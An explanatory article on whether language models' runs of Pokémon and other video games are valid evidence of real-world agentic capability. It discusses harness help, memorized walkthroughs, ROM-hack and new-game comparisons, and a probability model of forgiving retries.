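# Objections that video game performance poorly represents real-world agentic capability

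## Game runs by language models and the inference drawn from them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly read and write text. Since early 2025, developers and hobbyists have also had them play commercial video games, most often from the role-playing series Pokémon. The player explores a fictional region, catches and trains creatures, earns badges by beating eight "gym leaders", and finally defeats a champion. Because this takes a language model thousands of separate decisions, AI companies have cited such runs as evidence of agentic capability, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps by choosing actions, observing results and correcting errors without human direction. Critics doubt that the games show this ability, or at least that it would carry over to useful work.

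The best-known of these projects began around June 2024 as a hobby of David Hershey, who helps business customers of the AI company Anthropic build agents. He said in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he wanted to see how Anthropic's model Claude performs when it "needs to work over a very long period of time". Anthropic published a first result in February 2025, and Hershey's live stream of Claude playing Pokémon Red followed. In March, Joel Zhang, a software engineer not affiliated with Google, began streaming Google's model Gemini playing Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red.

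### How a language model plays a game

A language model takes in text and images and returns text, so it needs other software to play a video game. An emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy on an ordinary computer, runs the game. Software called a harness connects the emulator to the model. It sends the model observations, carries out the model's actions, stores its notes and may supply maps or other tools.

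The model plays in steps. The harness sends it a screenshot and the model's own notes. The model writes out some reasoning, often a paragraph, and then requests one or more button presses. The harness passes the presses to the emulator, waits for the picture to settle and captures the next screenshot. In one step that Engadget quoted, Claude wrote that it had met a wild Zubat on its way to map position (24,24) and should flee to conserve resources, then requested a single button press. The model receives nothing between screenshots, so it never sees the character walk into a tree that is blocking the path.

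A whole game is far too long to fit within a model's context limit, the maximum amount of text and images it can take in at once, and screenshots use up that limit quickly. Harnesses get around the limit with compaction, which replaces the model's older context with a summary so that the run can continue, and with notes that the model writes for itself. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* uses both in about 800 lines of code, written in 2026 to check one of Anthropic's claims. Every 20 steps, the model summarizes where it is and what it was doing, and the harness then discards the history, including old screenshots. The harness keeps the notes and shows them to the model at every step. The model has two tools, one for pressing buttons and one for overwriting the notes.

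Performance depends a good deal on what the model writes in those notes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 31 files after 14,000 steps, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and its character was still in the second town. At the same step count, the later Claude Opus 4.6 had ten files, sorted into folders, and had earned three badges.

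Most harnesses do more than this. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang et al., 2026) divides a harness into four parts: standing instructions, sub-agents (modules for one kind of problem, such as battles), skills (reusable routines, such as a route-finder), and memory. The paper's "minimalist" harness has generic instructions and leaves the other three parts empty. Its "expert" harness has all four filled in by hand, including a damage calculator and a list of objectives. Even the minimalist version gives the model a text map of the tiles around the character. A vision-only setup provides only screenshots and the model's own notes, with no data read from the game's memory, so "minimal" has no fixed meaning in this field.

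### The main runs

| Model and date | Game | Harness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Red | Screenshots, notes, data from game memory, a navigation tool | Three of eight badges after about 35,000 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Blue | Data from game memory, text map, helper agents; the developer changed it during play | Finished in 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run, from May 2025 | Blue | The same kind of harness, now fixed | Finished in 406.5 hours |
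| GPT-5, August 2025 | Red | Minimap, with goals and inventory on display | Finished in 6,470 steps |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | Crystal | Minimap and prompts | Finished in 9,454 steps, 108 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026 | Red | Screenshots with walkable tiles marked, notes, a zoom tool, saved screenshots | Finished |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | FireRed (a remake of Red) | Vision-only | Finished; Anthropic gave no steps or hours |

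The models clearly improved over these fifteen months. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges, whereas Claude 3.0 Sonnet had failed to leave the house where the game begins. GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in about a third of the 18,184 steps that OpenAI's earlier model o3 had taken, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had also finished FireRed with a vision-only harness.

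Step counts in different rows are not directly comparable, because a step may be a single press in one project and a long sequence in another. The harness for Opus 4.7 accepted longer sequences than its predecessors had, which lowers the step count even if the play is the same. Zhang stopped altering the harness before the second Gemini run began, but that run also used a newer version of the model, so the halving of the time has at least two possible causes.

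Comparisons with human players are also unreliable. The essay *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* estimated that Claude had taken perhaps 140 hours to earn three badges, while an average person finishes the entire game in 26. One commenter doubted that the 26-hour figure described an average person, and recalled getting stuck at age eight or nine in the first room, where Claude 3.0 Sonnet had also stopped. The essay's author conceded that the figure skews towards people who play a lot of games, but argued that even a six-year-old would get unstuck sooner than Claude did.

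### What developers said the runs showed

Anthropic drew the broadest conclusion, although its run was the weakest. After describing the three badges, Anthropic wrote that it expected "these capabilities to have a real-world impact far beyond playing games". It was referring to the model's ability to "maintain focus and accomplish open-ended goals", which it said would help developers build agents. Hershey made the commercial connection when he told Engadget that many customers care how effective Claude is as an agent.

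Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) uses the completed run of Pokémon Blue to illustrate planning over long periods. The report credits the agent with "remarkable long-term task coherence" despite "real and hallucinated setbacks". It also lists weaknesses, including a tendency to repeat old actions once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens (the word fragments models use to process text).

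By June 2026 the claim had become more specific. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it listed the FireRed run under "Vision" as a sign that the model "needs less scaffolding" (another word for the harness). Under memory, it reported that access to persistent files improved Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites the FireRed win, along with the solution of a longstanding open problem in mathematics, as a reason to find GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on a set of puzzle games surprising.

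The developers of the Pokémon projects were more careful. Hershey told Engadget that he did not know how useful the game would be as a benchmark, since Claude might lack only a tiny set of the skills needed to win. Zhang wrote on his project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), "Please don't consider this a benchmark", and pointed out that Gemini and Claude had different tools and received different information.

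### From games to work in three premises

None of these statements contains the whole argument. To get from a finished game to a claim about real work, one has to accept three things:

- Attribution: the model's own ability produced the result.
- Generality: that ability is general and not specific to the game.
- Transfer: real tasks demand the same ability.

The inference depends on three claims, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and it is only as strong as the weakest of them. A critic can accept that the model did everything itself but deny that its skill would carry over to another game, or accept both claims and deny that office work resembles a game at all.

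The objection about help from the harness is that if a programmer supplies the map, the route-finder and the list of objectives, the programmer deserves some of the credit for the win. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) complained in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that the public runs had mixed harness and model so thoroughly that nobody could tell which was responsible for the success. In their own competition, held in 2025 on the opening stretch of Pokémon Emerald, models without a harness completed effectively none of the route. Vision-only runs answer much of this objection, but not the related objection about single anecdotes. A single finished game may be partly due to luck, and Anthropic did not say how many attempts the FireRed win took.

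A model that has memorized walkthroughs may play a game well without being as capable at other tasks. This is a form of contamination, in which a model's training data includes material that gives away a test's solution, and few games have more such material on the internet than Pokémon. The result can still be attributed to the model, since whatever it remembers is its own, but remembering a route through Mt. Moon doesn't help it play a game nobody has written about or handle a company's accounts. Tuning for showcase games weakens both the attribution of the result to the model and the claim that its ability is general. When a developer spends months fitting a harness to one famous title, that work contributes to the result and may not carry over to the next title.

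Forgiving rules make success in a game weaker evidence of real-world capability. A player who loses a battle in Pokémon returns to an earlier point on the map and carries on. Some real tasks allow irrecoverable errors, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's records, after which no number of further attempts can complete the task. Defenders of games argue that long work mostly demands persistence and recovery from ordinary mistakes, and that games demand plenty of both.

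### Errors in both directions

The objections so far all warn that a success may overstate what a model can do. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue with little use of the Game Boy's raw pixels, and the harness supplied the necessary information as text from the game's memory. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model played roughly as well when Zhang removed the images altogether for part of the game. A reader who knows only that the model finished the game could easily overestimate its ability to read the screen.

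A failure, on the other hand, may understate a model's capability. If weak vision keeps a model from seeing a switch on the floor, it will fail a puzzle that it might have solved from a written description, and a spectator may wrongly attribute the failure to poor planning.

Harnesses can also hide ability. ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games on which GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, puts the player in unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions and scores how efficiently it acts compared with people. Its official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. The model had to work out each game again at every move, using only a list of past moves and brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, against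 an estimated 48% for the average human tester. OpenAI sells the model and plainly prefers the higher score, but the organizers of ARC-AGI-3 chose a generic harness because it makes comparisons between models fairer and shortcomings easier to see. The lower score measures the model with the same minimal support given to every model, while the higher score measures it roughly as OpenAI's customers use it.

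The same run can overstate a model's capability in some ways and understate it in others. On the 2025 stream, Claude received data from the game's memory that a human player never gets, but it also struggled with pixel art that a child can read at a glance. Marking every game result down by a fixed amount would not correct for this, because it is unclear whether the results should be adjusted up or down.

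The issue here is what psychologists and test designers call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Suppose a pupil who arrived from abroad last month takes a mathematics exam made up of long word problems in English. A low mark may reflect the pupil's English rather than their mathematical skill, and a high mark may reflect memory if a cousin sat the same paper last year and passed on the answers.

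Validity therefore applies to a particular interpretation of a score, and one game run can support some interpretations much better than others. Fable 5's win at FireRed is fairly direct evidence for Anthropic's June 2026 claim that the model can now see well enough to play without maps or data from the game's memory. The inference that the same model could do a month of someone's work unsupervised depends on all three premises.

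## Memorized walkthroughs and knowledge of the game

Six of the seven runs in the table above took place in Kanto, the region that Pokémon Red, Blue and FireRed share. Players have published maps and walkthroughs of Kanto since the 1990s, and a language model trained on internet text has very probably processed many of them. How much this weakens the inference from game performance to real-world capability depends on what the model memorized and how much that helped it play.

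### What a model can know about a game

Here, a model "knows" a fact about a game if it can state the fact before the screen reveals it. Some of these facts are useful in only one game, others almost everywhere.

Script knowledge is knowledge of one game's plot, places and solutions. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pokémon Red. Thirsty guards block the way into Saffron City, and the player gets past them by buying a drink from a vending machine on the roof of a department store in a different city. A person has to discover this by exploring, but GPT-5 can state the solution before the game starts.

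Genre knowledge covers what role-playing games have in common: townspeople give hints, a team should heal before a hard fight, and a locked door usually has a key somewhere. General knowledge is everything else the model brings to the game, such as reading, arithmetic and the common sense that something bad usually happens when a countdown ends.

Only script knowledge seriously undermines the inference from performance in games to performance at work. The inference assumes that the model decided for itself what to do next, and a model following a remembered script doesn't have to. It still has to carry the script out, which can be hard, but it doesn't have to explore or form a plan. Genre knowledge only limits how far the inference extends. A model that plays well because it understands role-playing games will probably manage another role-playing game, but it may not be able to keep a company's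 accounts. General knowledge doesn't weaken the inference, because the model has it in every job.

Script knowledge varies in detail. A model may have memorized that it must carry a parcel between two towns, but not where the gaps in the fences are. What it has memorized may also be wrong. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) mention in *SpeedrunBench* that Gemini 2.5 Pro confused two versions of Pokémon and predicted it would need tea at a point where the version it was playing requires soda.

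### Fable 5 in FireRed

Qingze Hu, a Pokémon fan, wrote the vision-only harness of about 800 lines described earlier. On 13 July 2026 Hu ran Claude Fable 5 on a Chinese fan translation of the game, with a limit of 2,000 steps. The model won the first gym badge at step 1,785, when the run had cost $65.40. It was on Route 3 with three Pokémon when the run ended, at a total cost of $73.50. Before reading the model's reasoning, Hu was ready to publish this as a successful replication of the first part of Anthropic's run.

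At step 78, just after picking its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would choose Charmander and start a battle. After that, it planned to go north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" at the shop and bring it back to Professor Oak in exchange for a Pokédex. None of this had appeared on the screen. The rival chose Charmander on the next step, and a shop clerk handed over the parcel at step 219. At step 1,725, the model recognized a minor opponent from his opening line about shorts and tried to recall which Pokémon he used.

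Hu had tried to prevent this by including the sentence "Do NOT rely on your memorized knowledge of Pokemon games" in the prompt and telling the model to trust only the screenshot and its own notes. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu concludes that a prompt cannot switch off such knowledge. The model arguably followed the letter of the rule, since it treated what it remembered as a guess until the screen confirmed it. A stricter rule would be hard to formulate, because a model that used no prior knowledge could not tell that a box of text is dialogue or that a shrinking bar is a creature's health.

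The parcel delivery shows beyond reasonable doubt that the model remembered the plot, but not how much that memory helped it earn the badge. Fable 5 had delivered the parcel by step 278 but did not reach Pewter City, where the first gym is, until step 1,381. It spent the roughly 1,100 steps in between on one more route, a forest, some battles and two catches, which a written walkthrough covers in a few paragraphs. It also had to bump into a ledge on Route 1 to learn that it could not climb it. The model seems to have known the game's layout rather badly, even though it knew the errands very well.

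### The failed Crystal run

Hu also ran the same model and harness on Pokémon Crystal, again in Chinese. Crystal begins in another region, Johto, and Fable 5 never got across Route 29, the game's first route. The session lasted 763 steps, and restarts sent the model back to the beginning three times, although its notes survived. It correctly worked out that the player can jump down ledges but not climb them. It was still trying one gap after another and recording each failure when Hu's Anthropic credit ran out.

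Hu's explanation is that the model has memorized Kanto scene by scene and Johto only in outline. That is possible, but Crystal is a poor example of an undocumented game. Ashok and colleagues asked frontier models how to progress through Red and Crystal, and the models gave the steps of both almost perfectly. Fable 5 correctly identified that it should head west to Cherrygrove City and run an errand for Mr. Pokémon, but it could not find the path. The failure is therefore better evidence of poor route-finding than of a missing walkthrough.

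### Fable 5 in a little-documented ROM hack

A better comparison came about a month later. Qingze Hu's *The Brave Wanderer* reports a second 2,000-step run with the same model, harness and rules, but on a Chinese translation of Pokémon Team Rocket Edition. The game is a ROM hack, a fan-made modification of a commercial game, from the Spanish-speaking Pokémon community. The player is a recruit in the criminal gang that is the enemy in the official games.

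| | FireRed | Team Rocket hack |
|---|---|---|
| Progress after 2,000 steps | First badge, then partway along Route 3 | Middle of the first mission |
| Time a person would need to get as far (Hu's estimate) | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Text the model produced | 513,000 tokens | 921,000 tokens |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
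| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |
| Updates to its notes | 68 | 66 |

The model covered about a third as much of the game, at a 54% higher cost, and reported being blocked 3.4 times as often. It still kept its notes as diligently as before and rarely sat looking at the same picture. After losing to a fellow recruit, it wrote a plan for the rematch, trained its team and won. But it did not know where to go, and Hu describes it as a wanderer who occasionally bumps into the next piece of the story.

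These figures are less reliable than they look. The human playing times are Hu's estimates, and because the harness cannot detect real collisions, the "blocked" figure counts how often the model wrote that word. The model wrote it 3.4 times as often in the ROM hack, but it also wrote 80% more text there. Per thousand tokens, it used the word about 1.9 times as often. Some of the extra text was presumably about being stuck, so a fair figure probably lies between the two.

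The two games also differ in difficulty. FireRed opens with a gentle tutorial, whereas the hack starts in a warehouse maze that Hu calls far nastier than Pallet Town. An experienced human player would slow down there too. The hack was also partly familiar to the model, since the maze is a location from the official FireRed and Fable 5 recalled that the original has doors with passwords. With only one run of each game, nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the missing walkthrough, the maze or chance.

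The maze is a less likely explanation for one failure, because the building Fable 5 needed to find stood in the open in the middle of town. At step 456 the model stood in front of it, described it as looking like a Pokémon Center, and walked on. At step 1,570 it accepted a task that involved a chef at the Pokémon Center on the same island, wrote this down, and went back to its base. At step 1,968 it was still guessing where the Center might be. In FireRed the model had known in advance which town it needed and what to do there, but here it had to connect a new errand with a place it had already seen, and it failed to do so.

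### Matched pairs of games

Ashok and colleagues made a similar comparison. They first asked models how to progress through Pokémon Red and Crystal and through two ROM hacks, Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism. The frontier models that answered almost perfectly on the official games got less than 30% right on the hacks. The team then had an agent built on Gemini-3.6-Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, play all four games.

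In Red, the agent planned on the first frame to trigger the scene with Professor Oak by trying to leave town. Within 100 steps it had picked a Pokémon, beaten its rival, reached the next city, collected the parcel and walked back to the laboratory. There its memory failed, and it kept trying to choose a first Pokémon again. In Brown, the same agent went in and out of the houses in the starting town and talked to people, but it never tried to walk south to the neighbouring town, where the player must go to get a first Pokémon. The agent's behaviour differed in the same way between Crystal and Prism.

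Brown requires a longer walk before the first reward, so difficulty is again a partial explanation. But the agent's plan on the first frame of Red cannot have come from anything it had seen, and a second pair of games had the same outcome, which makes an unlucky choice of map a less likely explanation. This is better evidence than Hu's that script knowledge speeds up the opening of a famous game. It applies only to the opening, since the agent soon got stuck in all four games.

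Fujinuma and colleagues tested models on Pokémon and Tuxemon, a similar open-source game that few people have written about. Instead of playing from screenshots, each model received a recording of button presses that reached the first gym and had 200 attempts to edit it into a faster one. All ten models made the Pokémon recording at least slightly faster, but four never produced a Tuxemon recording that reached the gym. A model's rank in one game did not predict its rank in the other (the correlation was -0.18, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation).

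The paper takes this as a sign that results on a popular title do not predict results on an unfamiliar one. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because no model improved the Pokémon recording by more than 1%, and a ranking based on such tiny differences could hardly have predicted anything. The four failures on Tuxemon are stronger evidence. However, two models shortened the Tuxemon recording by 6% to 7%, far more than any model achieved in Pokémon, which counts against the paper's interpretation.

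### Testing for recall directly

Another approach is to measure what a model remembers and test whether that explains its score. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) does this for Ace Attorney, a courtroom game in which the player exposes contradictions in testimony. Fans have posted complete transcripts online. The researchers asked eleven models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations of the first two cases from memory, then measured how closely the text matched the real script. Models that matched it more closely also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.773.

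The researchers then tried to make the memory useless by replacing the names of characters and items with labels such as "Evidence A", paraphrasing the background and the key contradictions, telling the models to forget the game, and requiring a causal argument for every action. The correlation fell to 0.617 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.192), and the paper concludes that it had disappeared.

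That conclusion is too strong. The reported p-value implies that the second test covered six models, and with so few models even a fairly high correlation can easily be due to chance. The correlation fell to 0.617 from the 0.870 that the paper reports for a six-model subset before the changes, which suggests that memory mattered less, but not that it stopped mattering. Because the researchers changed the names, wording, instructions and required reasoning all at once, nobody can tell which change lowered the correlation. Stronger models also tend both to remember more and to reason better, which would produce a correlation even if no model ever used the script.

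Models don't necessarily recall useful details about famous games, either. The same researchers shuffled the first ten frames of Super Mario Bros. and asked models to put them in order, and the best model placed only about 30% of them correctly. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, correctly answered 10.9% of questions about how to get from one location to another in Zork I, one of the best-known text adventures. Like Fable 5's trouble with ledges, these results suggest that models recall a game's story better than its layout.

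The surest way to exclude a remembered script is to build a new game. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGameArena*, built twelve and tested whether a representative model recognized them from screenshots. It named none of the twelve, but it named every game in two older test collections and two thirds of those in another. It could still describe how half of the new games worked. Lin and colleagues count this as a reduced form of leakage, but it is better described as genre knowledge, because anyone who has seen a few platform games can guess from one picture that the figure has to run and jump. Models playing a new game can still use genre conventions but have no script to remember, which is roughly what a fair test of generality needs.

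### Knowing a solution and failing to carry it out

Remembering a game sometimes hardly helps a model play it. *FlashAdventure* (2025) tested agents on 34 short adventure games from the browser-game era and asked two models ten questions about specific situations in a sample of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of having seen the games before. GPT-4o showed contamination and hallucination on three questions, and in one case it described what to do but did not do it when playing, which the paper calls a "knowing-doing gap". With the same harness, GPT-4o completed 4.6% of the games' milestones and Claude 6.6%.

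A single case is weak evidence, but in the same paper the researchers also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the correct list of subtasks for two games. In a Sherlock Holmes mystery, the model reached one milestone after 1,000 steps without the list and all of them in 758 steps with it. In an escape game that is set in a computer office and depends on recognizing complicated patterns, it failed to reach even the first milestone with the list.

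The Holmes result shows that a walkthrough can help a great deal, since a model that could barely start the game finished it when given the plan. The office result shows that the benefit depends on what makes a game hard. A remembered walkthrough removes most of the difficulty when the hard part is knowing what to do next, but it helps very little when the hard part is perception or spatial reasoning. Success in the second kind of game therefore reflects the model's own ability, even if it remembers a walkthrough.

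Other studies show the same gap. *GPTNT* (2026) uses a party game in which one player sees a bomb and a partner reads out the manual for defusing it. Some models could defuse parts of the bomb without a partner or the manual, so they must have learned the rules in training, but this knowledge was much less visible when they played the full game with a partner. In Ace Attorney, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced the script slightly more closely than OpenAI's o1 did, but scored 6 points to o1's 26.

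### A new game described in text

All of Hu's runs depend on vision, so poor vision could explain some of the failures that seem to come from not having a memorized walkthrough. ndwang's *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2, and What It Says* avoided this problem with software that gave Claude the complete state of the game as text, including the rules of every effect in play. Slay the Spire 2 is a card game that came out in March 2026. Its predecessor is popular and thoroughly documented, but the sequel's new characters, cards and enemies were too recent to be in the models' training data.

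Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 played four games between them as the Necrobinder, a new character, and never beat the boss of the first act. The character has a skeletal companion that absorbs damage and strengthens one of its attacks, so building it up helps with both defence and offence. The text explained this on every turn, but neither model ever based its play on it.

Opus then played the Ironclad, a character from the original game. It won the first act and got deep into the second, where it met a boss new to the sequel. The boss started a countdown from four and gave the player cards that delay it. The countdown's description suggested that something bad would happen at zero. Opus reasoned that it didn't know what would happen, decided to observe, and died four turns later.

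The Ironclad is a simpler character, only the stronger model played it, and Opus could draw on notes from the earlier games, so the game was not the near-perfect controlled experiment that ndwang calls it. The death to the new boss is still informative without a comparison between characters, because the model could read everything relevant and needed general knowledge about countdowns. In the same games, both models kept refusing new cards, reasoning that a small deck is better, which is sound advice later in the game but ruinous at the start. They repeated a strategy rule from the first game without the conditions under which it holds.

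### Success without a walkthrough

Those were models of early 2026, and scores on the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, discussed earlier, are evidence that language models can play more than what they have memorized. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on a set of games the organizers keep private rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. A score of 100% means solving every level at least as efficiently as people who are new to it.

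ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on that set with a standard harness that lets the model carry its own notes forward. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, though *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it needed a special adapter from its provider.

These scores show that a current model can work out an unfamiliar game from scratch, but not that it can do so in a game as long as Pokémon. Ashok and colleagues point out that the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles are fairly simple and put everything on the screen, while Pokémon Brown takes thousands of steps and requires the player to explore a world that is mostly off screen. Neither they nor Hu tested a model as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra on a ROM hack.

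### The reply that earlier models knew the same walkthroughs

Defenders of the Pokémon runs can reply that memorized walkthroughs are not enough to finish the game. Walkthroughs were online long before any model finished it, and Claude 3.0 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet presumably learned from them, yet neither came close to finishing. In late 2025, viewers of the Claude stream watched Opus 4.5 circle a gym for about 8,000 steps. It associated the move Cut with getting in, but tried to cut through the roof while a tree it could have cut stood in plain view.

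The reply succeeds against the crude form of the objection, that a win is nothing but recitation, because something other than the existence of walkthroughs must have changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5. But some of the progress from model to model may be more accurate recall. Hu asked a Qwen model of 27 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier system, to name the three Pokémon from which a FireRed player chooses, and it mixed up creatures from two later generations of games. A different Qwen model, playing Crystal, misidentified its location as Professor Oak's laboratory in Kanto. Fable 5 gets such details right, and Hu wondered whether it had been specially trained on Pokémon.

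Hu has proposed an easy test, which is to ask models from several companies the same obscure questions about FireRed and compare their answers. If two models answered equally well but one got much further in the game, recall could not explain the difference.

### The comparison with professional documentation

A second reply is that people also rely on documented knowledge at work. Tax advisers need to know the tax code, and programmers benefit from remembering how common libraries work. Most paid work consists of applying this kind of knowledge, so a model that has learned it from manuals has an advantage at such work. A test that removed that advantage would measure the wrong thing.

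This is right about manuals, but a manual explains how a tool or a set of rules works in general, while a walkthrough lists the moves for a particular case. An accountant who knows the tax code still has to find out which receipts a client has lost. In Pokémon, knowing that water attacks beat fire types is like having a manual, and knowing to "collect Oak's Parcel in Viridian City" is like having a walkthrough. Some real tasks, such as installing standard software, do come with something close to a walkthrough, and a win at FireRed is more relevant to those than the critics allow. But there is no walkthrough for a company's own code or a client's own accounts.

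Games can test the skill that professionals actually use, if the model gets a manual for a game it has never seen. The Slay the Spire 2 runs in early 2026 came close to this, because Claude saw the rules in plain English on every turn, but it made poor use of them. On this basis, ndwang, who works on AI agents for accelerator physics, suspected that models look competent in science mainly because the science is already in their training data. That is now hard to defend as a general claim, because OpenAI reported that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a mathematical problem with no existing solution to remember. A model may be able to go beyond its documentation in one field and still depend on it in another.

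### What a shuffled map would settle

Hu planned the cleanest test but had not yet run it when the second article appeared. It would use the official FireRed with its map secretly rearranged, leaving the graphics, controls, characters and battle rules unchanged. A model that remembers Viridian City as lying to the north would walk the wrong way. This test would remove the main weakness of the ROM hack comparison, in which the whole game changed along with the documentation.

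Changing names alone would not rule out memorization. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes a test with disguised versions of tic-tac-toe, in which the rules looked new but the underlying positions and winning moves were the same. The models played about as well as before, but their reasoning showed that they had often recognized the game. When a model recognizes the game, the experimenter cannot tell whether it is reasoning or remembering. Shuffling a game's map changes the solution itself, so a model that recognizes the game still has to work out the answer.

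If Fable 5 reached the first badge about as quickly on shuffled maps as on the real one, its memory of the real map could not have helped it much, and the objection would be much weaker. A far slower run would be harder to interpret, because the model might have lost the help of its memory or been misled by it.

Lin and colleagues found a case of the latter in a game whose floor tiles drop away one at a time. Claude Opus 4.7 learned to find a safe tile and stay there, which tripled its score. When the tiles began to fall in clusters, it did 76% worse with the same advice than with none. An experimenter could separate the two effects by telling the model in some runs that the map has changed. The experiment would also need several different shuffles, with human players tested on each, because a rearranged map may be harder than one that professional designers laid out.

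Even on a shuffled map, the plot would be the same, so Fable 5 would still know that a parcel is waiting in a shop and would only have to find the shop. To test whether it can work out what to do as well as where to go, the errands would also have to change. Epoch AI, a research group, avoided the problem by testing models on a little-known card game, Earthborne Rangers, instead of modifying a famous game.

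## Forgiving game rules and unlimited retries

A player without a walkthrough can finish Pokémon by trying things until something works, because a wrong guess rarely causes a lasting setback. Some critics conclude that a finished run is better evidence of patience than of planning.

### The argument that players "fail upwards"

The argument came up in an online discussion in spring 2025, around the time Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue. A forecaster who was already doubting a week-old opinion about AI progress mentioned the win, but noted that it had relied on changes to the harness during play. Another participant was surprised that Pokémon mattered at all, and wrote that even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the whole game at its launch, it would have changed nothing.

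The critic argued that progress in Pokémon can't be reversed. A player can't lose a badge or undo a victory over a gym leader, and the game has no dead ends. Anyone with a reasonable chance of blundering through each fight or maze will therefore "fail upwards" to the end. The critic also argued that players don't have to plan how to divide up the long task, because the game presents it as a series of short, self-contained challenges. The forecaster replied that they had never played Pokémon, and that this might be an important gap in their education.

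Almost nothing in Pokémon is final, as the critic says, but the player has to do more of the planning than the critic suggests. The game blocks progress until the player completes the next errand, such as bringing a drink to the thirsty guards outside Saffron City, but often doesn't reveal what that errand is. The agent that played Pokémon Brown never tried the road south from its starting town, even though it was in no danger there.

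The argument also depends on the player having a reasonable chance at each challenge. Claude 3.0 Sonnet played under the same forgiving rules and never left the first house.

### A model of gates and retries

A short calculation shows how much it matters whether mistakes are final. Suppose a player must pass n gates in sequence to complete a task. Each attempt at a gate succeeds with probability p and causes an irrecoverable error with probability q. Otherwise nothing changes and the player tries again.

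To pass a gate on attempt k, the player must first make k − 1 attempts that change nothing, so the probability of passing on attempt k is (1 − p − q)^(k−1) × p. Summing over all k gives the probability of eventually passing the gate, p/(p + q). The player must pass all n gates, so the probability of completing the task is (p/(p + q))^n.

Suppose a player must pass 50 gates and succeeds on one attempt in five at each gate. If no mistake is final, the player is certain to finish, after 250 attempts on average. If one attempt in a hundred ruins the task, the same player finishes about 9% of the time.

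| Chance of passing a gate on each attempt | No attempt is fatal | 1 attempt in 1,000 is fatal | 1 attempt in 100 is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Certain, after 2,500 attempts on average | 9% | About 2 in a billion |
| 20% | Certain, after 250 | 78% | 9% |
| 80% | Certain, after about 63 | 94% | 54% |

When no attempt can end the run, very weak and very strong players both finish the game, and only the number of attempts distinguishes them. In a game like Pokémon, the step count is therefore better evidence of skill than the win. When one attempt in a hundred ends the run, winning also becomes evidence of skill, because weak players almost never win. They need more attempts at each obstacle, and each extra attempt is another chance to end the run.

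No player has unlimited retries, because every step costs money. Hu's run of Pokémon Crystal ended when the credit ran out. With a limit of 250 attempts and no fatal errors, the player with a 20% chance of success per attempt finishes slightly more than half the time, and a player with a 10% chance almost never finishes. A win within a tight budget can therefore be good evidence of skill, even in a forgiving game.

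For simplicity, the model assumes that all gates are equally hard, that the probabilities never change, that a failed attempt leaves the task exactly as it was, and that attempts are independent, so a failure is no evidence about whether the next try will succeed. Real runs violate all of these assumptions to some degree, especially independence.

### What happened to Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 spent about four days and 8,000 steps circling a gym without seeing the tree it had to cut to get in. If each lap took 40 steps, it made 200 attempts. A player with an independent 5% chance of seeing the tree on each lap would have less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of missing it all 200 times. So either Opus 4.5 had almost no chance of seeing the tree, or its attempts were not independent.

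Opus 4.5 gave up and went to a different part of the game, the Team Rocket Hideout. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately. On earlier laps it had kept walking past the tree because it was looking for an open path. This suggests that retries don't help much when every attempt relies on the same false assumption.

This counts partly against the critic, because forgiving rules alone did not get Opus 4.5 into the gym; it first had to drop an assumption. But the rules made the mistake easy to recover from. The game let Opus 4.5 leave, do something else and return, and the gym leader was no stronger after four wasted days.

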